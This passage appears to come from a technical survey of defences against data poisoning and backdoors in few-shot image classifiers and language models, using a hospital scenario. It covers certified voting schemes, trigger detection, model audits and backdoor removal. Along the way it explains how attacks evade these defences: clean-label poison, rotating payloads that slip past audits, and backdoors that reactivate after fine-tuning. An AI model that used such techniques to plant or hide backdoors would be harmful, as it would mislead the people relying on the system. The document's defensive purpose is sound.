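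Wang and colleagues also let a model abstain when none of its training images was close to the test image. In the hospital calculation, with 100 models trained on one scan each, abstaining would leave the right answer with 20 votes and the wrong answers with none, so the vote would tolerate about ten changes instead of none.

Another option is to let every model use all the images but only its own group's labels. Levine and Feizi did this by training one encoder on the unlabelled images and then a small classifier on each group's labels. With 1,000 groups of 50 labels on CIFAR-10, a single model's accuracy rose from 23% to 76%, and the vote's from 45% to 89%. For half the test images, the vote was guaranteed to stay correct even if 392 labels were wrong.

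In an extreme case, each model received one labelled image of a handwritten 1 or 7. The program first sorted all 13,007 images into two clusters without using labels, so a single label was enough to name both. The vote was right on 95.5% of test images, and the guarantee covered 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total.

These guarantees cover only flipped labels, not altered images, so they offer no protection against the attacks on unlabelled data by Carlini or by Shejwalkar and colleagues. A poisoned image could change the shared encoder and so influence every vote.

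Bagging is an older voting method in which each model trains on a random sample of the data, so one example can influence several models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that its guarantee is probabilistic. The defender has to estimate how often a randomly trained model gives each answer, which takes many models. Fixed, separate groups avoid this estimate, though poison can reach slightly more of the models. With 60,000 labels, 200 of them flipped, and 50 labels per model, Levine and Feizi calculate that the poison reaches 15.4% of randomly sampled models, compared with at most 16.7% of models trained on separate groups.

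*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which extends DPA by using each group to train several models in a fixed pattern. A poisoned example can then affect several votes. But the defender knows which votes each group can affect, and some of those models may already vote for another answer. Counting the possible damage group by group can therefore give a stronger guarantee than assuming that every change removes a vote from the leading answer.

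### A guarantee for a handful of scans

A vote records which condition a model ranked most likely, but not how close the decision was. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes a defence for few-shot classifiers that uses this extra information. To classify a new scan, the program measures the distance between the new scan's features and those of every labelled scan. For each condition, it discards the K′ smallest and K′ largest distances and averages the rest, then chooses the condition with the smallest average.

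With five scans per condition and K′ = 2, only the middle distance remains. Suppose a patient's scan is at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the scans of condition A, and 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 from those of B. The middle distances are 3 and 9, so the answer is A. An attacker who alters two A scans can raise A's middle distance to at most 5, by moving the nearest two far away. Altering two B scans can lower B's middle distance to 7. Even if the attacker does both, the answer is still A. If the attacker alters a third A scan, only two unaltered A scans remain, and the attacker can make A's middle distance as large as they like.

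For K scans with distances d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_K, altering T of them can raise the trimmed average to at most

(d_{K′+1+T} + … + d_{K−K′+T}) / (K − 2K′)

The formula for the lowest possible average is the same, with −T in place of +T. The prediction cannot change if the winner's highest possible average is below every other condition's lowest, however the T alterations are divided between them. T cannot exceed K′, which must be less than half of K, so the guarantee never covers a class in which half the scans are poisoned.

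The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything and can change both pixels and labels, provided each condition still has K scans. Wang, Zou and Jia also proved that no stronger guarantee is possible for this rule, because an attacker who altered one more scan than the guarantee allows could change the answer or force a tie.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and is guaranteed to still get right despite a given number of poisoned examples. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured this for FCert and their own method, LeFCert. Both classifiers used CLIP as the encoder and ten labelled images for each of five classes. The table gives results for 500 test images from each of two collections of photographs.

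| Method and dataset | No poison | 1 poisoned | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCert, small photographs | 85% | 80% | 72% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| LeFCert, small photographs | 99% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| FCert, larger photographs | 88% | 82% | 76% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| LeFCert, larger photographs | 99% | 96% | 93% | 85% | 71% | 0% |

Both methods fail when five images are poisoned. This is only 10% of the support set, but all five could be in one class and make up half of that class.

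FCert's advantage over plain voting is uncertain. Wang, Zou and Jia found that FCert consistently outperformed DPA and bagging. When Lai and colleagues tested FCert and DPA with three poisoned images, FCert's certified accuracy was 72%, 70% and 66% on three datasets, and DPA's was 60%, 66% and 66%. Each figure comes from only about 50 test images, so the largest gap is about six images.

### Adding text and limiting the changes

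LeFCert improves on FCert by comparing the new image with CLIP's text features for a sentence about each class, as well as with the labelled images. An attacker who alters the labelled images cannot change these text features. LeFCert also trims the distances that set how much weight the text gets.

A classifier that used only the text would be immune to poisoned support images. Lai and colleagues do not include one in their comparison of certified methods, so it is hard to tell how much the trimming adds to the text. A text-only classifier might work badly for the hospital, because CLIP may be poor at identifying rare lung conditions from their names alone.

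Another version of LeFCert assumes the attacker can make only small changes to each image. It adds random noise to the images and removes it with an image generator, which limits how far a small change can move the features. On the larger photographs, its certified accuracy was 48% with seven poisoned images. The calculations took about an hour, compared with 5.5 seconds for the basic version.

Lai and colleagues permitted only tiny changes, with a total length of at most 0.1. The support-set attack by Liu and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to about 3%. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing every pixel of such an image by that much gives a length of about 12, so this guarantee would not cover an attack of that strength.

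A third version makes a more realistic assumption. Most certificates are calculated for each patient separately, as if the attacker could choose the worst possible poison for each one. But the hospital has only one support set, so the same few poisoned scans must work against every patient the attacker wants to harm. When Lai and colleagues took this into account, the share of larger photographs with a correct and guaranteed answer rose from 71% to 85% with four poisoned images. The higher figure guarantees how many answers will stay correct, but not which ones.

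### Text written word by word

DPA can certify a classifier that chooses among a few answers, but a language model writing a letter generates it one token at a time. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain why DPA's vote can't be applied directly to generated text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the second. There are also an enormous number of possible letters, many of them equally acceptable.

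Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two guarantees. Stability means the attacker cannot change the text at all, and validity means the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text. The hospital often does not need stability, because a letter that begins "Your scan" is no worse than one that begins "The scan".

Suppose 50 models vote on the next word. Twenty choose "your", 17 choose "the", and the other 13 votes are spread among harmless words. An attacker needs to switch only two votes from "your" to "the" to make "the" win. If the attacker wants a harmful word that no model chose, they have to switch 13 votes to it from the two leaders, which leaves it with 13 votes and the leaders with 12 each. Switching 12 would not be enough. A method called Targeted Partition Aggregation finds the smallest number of changed votes that would let a given word win.

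In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, this method guaranteed that an attacker who changed up to 0.5% of the training data could not make a model issue certain harmful commands to other software. For models trained on preferences, it guaranteed stability for only eight tokens, or a few words. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers gave considerably stronger guarantees than DPO. Training on separate groups also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

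The main drawback is the computation needed to generate text. All the models vote on every token, so 50 models require about 50 times as much computation as one. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay by fine-tuning only part of each model, but this weakened the guarantees. A hospital with 20 sample letters would also have too few to divide among many models.

Voting on complete answers would avoid the vote at every token, but answers that mean the same thing can split the vote if they are worded differently. *SMSR* (2026) studies language-model agents that keep a memory of past interactions, which an attacker can poison without touching the training data. If seven clean runs express the same answer in seven different ways and three poisoned runs repeat one sentence exactly, the poisoned answer wins with three votes, because each clean wording gets only one. In one of its tests, voting on the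 verdict instead of the exact words cut the attacker's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, but still left it at 37.8%.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that a prediction won't change, even if the prediction is wrong. If 45 of 50 models misdiagnose a patient because the condition looks unusual, the wrong diagnosis gets a strong guarantee. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which researchers can identify because they know the right answers for their test images. A hospital doesn't know the right answer for a new patient, so it can't treat a large lead in the vote as proof that the diagnosis is correct.

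The hospital also has to judge how many examples an attacker could have altered. One dishonest contributor who supplies ten scans can affect up to ten of DPA's groups. The proof would still work if the hash used the contributor's identity instead of the pixels, since each contributor would then influence only one model. The guarantee would hold up to a certain number of dishonest contributors instead of poisoned scans, although an attacker could get around it by contributing under several names.

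DPA's guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger. As long as the number of changes stays within the limit, a scan with the corner marker gets the same diagnosis as it would from models trained on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger cannot mislead clean models by itself. A patch designed to shift the encoder's features might mislead them. The certificates also do not cover the attack by Liu and colleagues, which altered all 25 support images.

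The few-shot certificates also require a clean encoder. Wang, Zou and Jia assume that a trusted company supplies it and leave compromised encoders to future work. A compromised encoder could make every distance and every vote wrong.

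## Testing and repairing a trained model with few clean examples

The hospital also needs a way to check a model that someone else trained, and it may come to distrust the data used to train its own model. Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can miss behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, so measuring accuracy on clean examples is not enough.

### What a small test can rule out

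Suppose a model makes no mistakes on n independent test scans. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n unless n is very small.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
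| 300 | 1% |

If the hospital holds back one scan of each condition, it has only five tests. It could instead train its classifier 25 times, leaving out a different scan each time, and check whether the classifier diagnoses that scan correctly. That gives 25 tests, although each one tests a slightly different classifier.

These limits apply only to scans like those in the test. If no test scan carries the corner marker, a model that misdiagnoses every marked scan can still pass, whether the test uses 60 scans or 60,000. Guessing triggers doesn't help much either, because a four-by-four patch of black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns, and the attacker also chooses the patch's size and position.

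Finding the right trigger is the hard part, and once the hospital has it, a few tests are enough to check for the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor works on 90% of scans, and an unpoisoned model mistakes other conditions for A 5% of the time. If the hospital adds the marker to three scans of other conditions, the backdoored model labels all three as A 73% of the time. An unpoisoned model does so about once in 8,000 attempts.

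### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tests each class by searching for a pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class when pasted onto them. A class is suspicious if a single small pattern works on images from all the other classes. The tester needs the model's weights and a set of clean images.

With 25 scans, the search would probably raise false alarms. The hospital has only 20 scans of other conditions to use in testing condition A, and a program that can adjust hundreds of pixels may well find a patch that makes even an unpoisoned model label all 20 as A. The hospital would then have to judge whether one patch is abnormally small by comparing it with only four others.

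Poisoned language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so testers can also search for triggers in the text a model generates. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) collect strings that recur in this text and check whether adding each one to a prompt changes the model's answers. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested this method on four models with known triggers, and the method caught two. In one of those two, the trigger appeared in 288 of 510 generated texts.

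The method flagged none of 18 models with the kind of poison used in *PoisonForge*, where the task itself acts as the trigger. Their median suspicion score was 0.14, compared with 0.17 for clean models. Fragments of the planted content appeared in the text from all 18, but there was no trigger phrase to reconstruct.

### Hiding parts of an input

Other tools check each input as it arrives. STRIP replaces some of the words in a text and flags the text if the model's answer is unusually stable, because a trigger may be determining the answer regardless of the other words. It chooses the replacement words using statistics from the training examples, and these statistics are unreliable when there are few examples.

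*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi et al., 2023) describes a method for use with few labelled examples. It hides random words in a text and flags the text if the model's output varies unusually much, since hiding the trigger removes the cause of the answer. To measure this variation, the method ranks the labelled examples by how similar the model's output for each is to its output for the new text, then checks how much the ranking changes as it hides different words.

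Xi and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with 16 labelled examples per class, five text datasets and five backdoor attacks. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on about 5% of clean texts. The method missed at most 10.9% of texts containing a trigger, while STRIP missed between 60% and 99%. ONION, which looks for words that don't fit their context, missed fewer than the method in three of the 25 combinations of dataset and attack, although Xi and colleagues claim their method had the lowest miss rate in every case.

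Detection improved steadily as the number of labelled examples rose from four to 64 per class, and 16 were often enough. Xi and colleagues did not test one example per class. The method worked less well with prompts made of ordinary words instead of trained vectors, missing up to 38% of texts with triggers.

A simplified calculation shows the difficulty for an attacker. Suppose a text has n words, one of which is the trigger. Hiding the trigger changes the model's output score by g, and hiding any other word changes nothing. Across all n ways of hiding one word, the standard deviation of the score is

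g √(n − 1) / n

To stay below the detection threshold, the attacker has to make g small, which weakens the backdoor. But triggers are harder to detect in long texts, because the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.24g for 17 words and only 0.10g for 101. The texts in these experiments averaged between 10 and 24 words, so the results may not carry over to full radiology reports.

### Comparing a model with the one it came from

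If the hospital has fine-tuned a model, or bought a fine-tuned one, it may still be able to query the original. The audit by Sun and colleagues compares the two models in two steps and needs no labelled examples, training data or access to weights.

1. Both models read the same prompts from 141 different tasks. At each position the program compares their probabilities for the next token, p and q, using

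   D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m)

D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The program selects the three tasks with the largest average D and collects 90 answers from each model for each task. It reports poisoning if some new string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

The researchers tested the audit on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the correct task for 56 of them. In 53 models the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task, and the audit identified the correct task for 45 of these. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

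The first step saves time and makes the program more accurate. When the researchers skipped it and searched all 141 tasks, the program wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the correct task for only 16 of the poisoned ones.

Small amounts of poison were harder to find. Even when the researchers told the program which task to check, it detected 15 of 36 models with 10 poisoned examples and 25 of 36 with 50. This is partly because the weaker attacks put their content into fewer answers.

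Harmless fine-tuning can also introduce recurring phrases. One clean model triggered an alarm because it kept writing "make sure". The hospital's patient letters probably share many stock phrases, so someone would have to read the flagged strings and decide which ones belong in the letters.

The audit depends on guessing roughly where to look. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the program passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also missed a model that put the word "Birds" into 92% of its poems, because the original model used that word too. A backdoor already in the original model would be equally hard to find, since both models would have it.

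An attacker who knows the method can vary the wording. Attacks were weaker in 12 models where the planted content took several forms, and the audit caught both of the attacks that still succeeded. However, an earlier attack that rotated through five names succeeded and escaped detection because no single name reached the 60% threshold.

Access to the models' internal activations did not improve the audit. Comparing average activations in the last layer ranked the poisoned task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 models, and using the output of the last attention layer raised this to 29. The first step above did so for 73. Comparing activations with those of clean fine-tuned models ranked the task in the top three for all 108, but this requires a clean model trained on the same task. One such comparison also ranked the task first in all three clean models trained on it, so a high rank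 did not prove poisoning.

The experiments also bear on whether LoRA makes models easier to poison. The researchers trained all the weights in 72 models. Sixteen of these learned the planted behaviour well, all at the higher learning rate. This supports the suspicion that learning rates explain part of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in *PoisonForge*.

### Removing a backdoor

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train the model on clean data. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that its fine-tuning method can remove backdoors from image classifiers within a few passes through the data. But Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, warn that long fine-tuning on a small dataset usually leads to overfitting, and that the model can keep some information about the trigger.

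Clean training can also be slow to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia a language-switching backdoor using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. Each backdoor worked almost every time before they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoors then weakened slowly and at different rates. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A short trial of clean training may therefore be a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. In their fine-tuning experiments, 100,000 clean examples nearly erased a backdoor, but the hospital has only 20 letters.

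Pruning removes the parts of the network that produce the backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning first changes each neuron's weights slightly, in whichever direction makes the predictions worse. A backdoored network then tends to assign clean images to the attacker's class, which reveals the neurons responsible. Chai and Chen repeated this with different numbers of clean photographs. The predictions leaned towards the attacker's class when there were enough photographs, but with ten they spread almost evenly over all the classes, and pruning removed the backdoor much less effectively.

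Adversarial unlearning searches for something that acts like a trigger and then changes the model so that it no longer responds. Chai and Chen's version multiplies every weight in the network by a number between 0 and 1. The list of these numbers, m, is chosen to minimise

α L(x; m) + β max L(x + Δ; m) + γ‖m‖₁

where L is the average loss on the clean images x, and the maximum is over patterns Δ up to a fixed total size. The program alternates between two tasks. It finds the pattern Δ that does most harm when added to all the clean images, then turns down the weights that make the model vulnerable to it. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, and the last one pushes the program to turn down more weights.

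Chai and Chen report that this method removes backdoors even in the one-shot setting, which normally means one clean example per class, and that other methods do not. The pattern it finds need not be the attacker's trigger, as long as both depend on the same weights. They count a backdoor as removed when the attack's success rate falls below 1.5 times the rate expected from guessing. With ten classes, that threshold is 15%.

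That standard is strict when there are many classes. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) repaired a classifier of 43 traffic signs with 1,000 clean images, about 23 per class. A repair based on Neural Cleanse reduced attack success from 97.4% to 18.8%, and I-BAU, an earlier form of adversarial unlearning, reduced it to 12.6%. With 43 classes, Chai and Chen's threshold would be 3.5%, so neither repair would count as complete.

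### Whether the backdoor comes back

A repaired model may pass every test and still be easy to poison again. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that repaired models quickly relearned their backdoors from very few poisoned examples. The paper attributes this to repairs that leave the model too close to its backdoored state, and proposes extra training to move it further away. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* found that almost all the defences tested made the same backdoor easier to plant a second time. A hospital that repairs its classifier and then keeps adding scans from the same website could undo the repair.

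Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor that stays dormant while the victim inspects the model and reactivates when the victim later fine-tunes it, regardless of which layers they train.

An attacker who controls the training process can do more than poison the data. Masked diffusion language models write by filling in hidden words, which they learn to do from text where a program has hidden some of the words. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the attacker changes how the program hides them. The resulting backdoor lasted longer under fine-tuning on clean data than one made by ordinary data poisoning.

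### Finding examples to trust

In their survey of multimodal models, Li and colleagues note that defences applied after training rely on a small set of clean data. But a hospital with few labelled examples may have little data it can be sure is clean. Zeng and colleagues measured what happens when some poisoned data gets into the trusted set.

| Tool and size of trusted set | Measure | All clean | Poison in the trusted set | Result with poison |
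|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, 100 photographs | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 1 | 3.1% |
| MNTD, 1,000 handwritten digits | Detection score | 99.9 | 10 | 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse repair, 1,000 traffic signs | Attack success left | 18.8% | 30 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU repair, 1,000 traffic signs | Attack success left | 12.6% | 8 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net, 100 photographs | Accuracy | 91.2% | 20 wrong labels | 81.8% |

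The frequency detector looks for traces that triggers leave in an image's fine detail. MNTD learns to recognise backdoored models from 256 clean and 256 poisoned models, and is scored on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect detection gets 100. In four of the five tests, 3% poison or less was enough to undermine the tool, and one poisoned scan among the hospital's 25 would be 4%.

Checking by eye does not reliably produce a clean enough set. Zeng and colleagues gave 48 professional annotators sets of 1,000 small photographs, 100 of them poisoned. On average, the annotators missed about 8% of poisoned images that had only a wrong label, 11% of those with a wrong label and a trigger, and 86% of clean-label poison. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. If an annotator keeps everything that looks clean, a set with triggers and wrong labels is still 1.3% poisoned, more than it took to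 defeat I-BAU. With clean-label poison, the rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%. Radiologists may do better on full-size scans, but the study gives little reason to expect them to see small changes to pixels.

Tools that need fewer clean examples have an advantage because a small random sample is more likely to be free of poison. If 1% of a large pool is poisoned, ten randomly chosen examples are all clean about 90% of the time, 100 are all clean about 37% of the time, and 1,000 almost never are.

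Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for a clean subset inside a poisoned dataset. It assumes that a model trained only on clean examples will do badly on poisoned ones. Ideally, it would divide the data into a training part B and a remainder so as to maximise

Σ ℓ(θ(B), z), summed over every example z outside B

where θ(B) is the model trained on B, and B contains at least half the data. Trying every division is impossible, so a small network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 instead, and trains alternately with the classifier. The program does this several times, tests each example in randomly cropped, rotated and blurred forms, and keeps the examples with the highest average weights in each class.

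In tests with 12 kinds of poison on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. Repairs using sets chosen this way cut attack success on the traffic signs to 16.4% with Neural Cleanse and 10.7% with I-BAU, slightly lower than with randomly chosen clean images. Zeng and colleagues also tried two attacks that added noise to the poisoned images to raise their weights. The selected images were still clean, but the researchers leave open whether a better attack could succeed.

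Meta-Sift needs a large labelled dataset in which most examples of each class are clean, and it can confidently identify only about 5% of the dataset as clean. That would be 250 of 5,000 labelled scans, but only one of the hospital's 25. Meta-Sift also tends to select examples that the model scores as consistent, so it would probably leave out unusual cases of a rare condition.

In theory, a small trusted set can help a great deal. In the earlier example of two diagnostic rules that disagree only on scans with a shadow, a single trusted scan with the shadow shows which rule is correct, however much of the other data is poisoned. If a tenth of scans have the shadow, 22 random trusted scans will include at least one 90% of the time. In general, if two rules disagree on a share ε of scans, a random set of ln(1/δ)/ε trusted scans has a probability of at least 1 − δ of including one that shows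 which rule is correct.

MW-Net similarly uses a trusted set to learn how much weight to give each training example, so that the model does well on the trusted examples. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, with a fifth of all training labels changed at random, using 100 trusted photographs (ten per class) raised accuracy from 70% to 91%.

This reasoning fails if the backdoor's trigger never appears in the trusted scans. A clean model and a backdoored one then give the same predictions on every trusted scan, so adding more scans of the same kind does not help distinguish the two models.

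Trusted data may be easier to find for a borrowed encoder. Chai and Chen assume that the defender's clean images resemble the model's original training data, which for many encoders consists of everyday photographs. The hospital could take such photographs itself and use them to repair the encoder before fitting a classifier to its 25 scans. However, Chai and Chen tested complete classifiers, so it is unknown how well this would work for an encoder.
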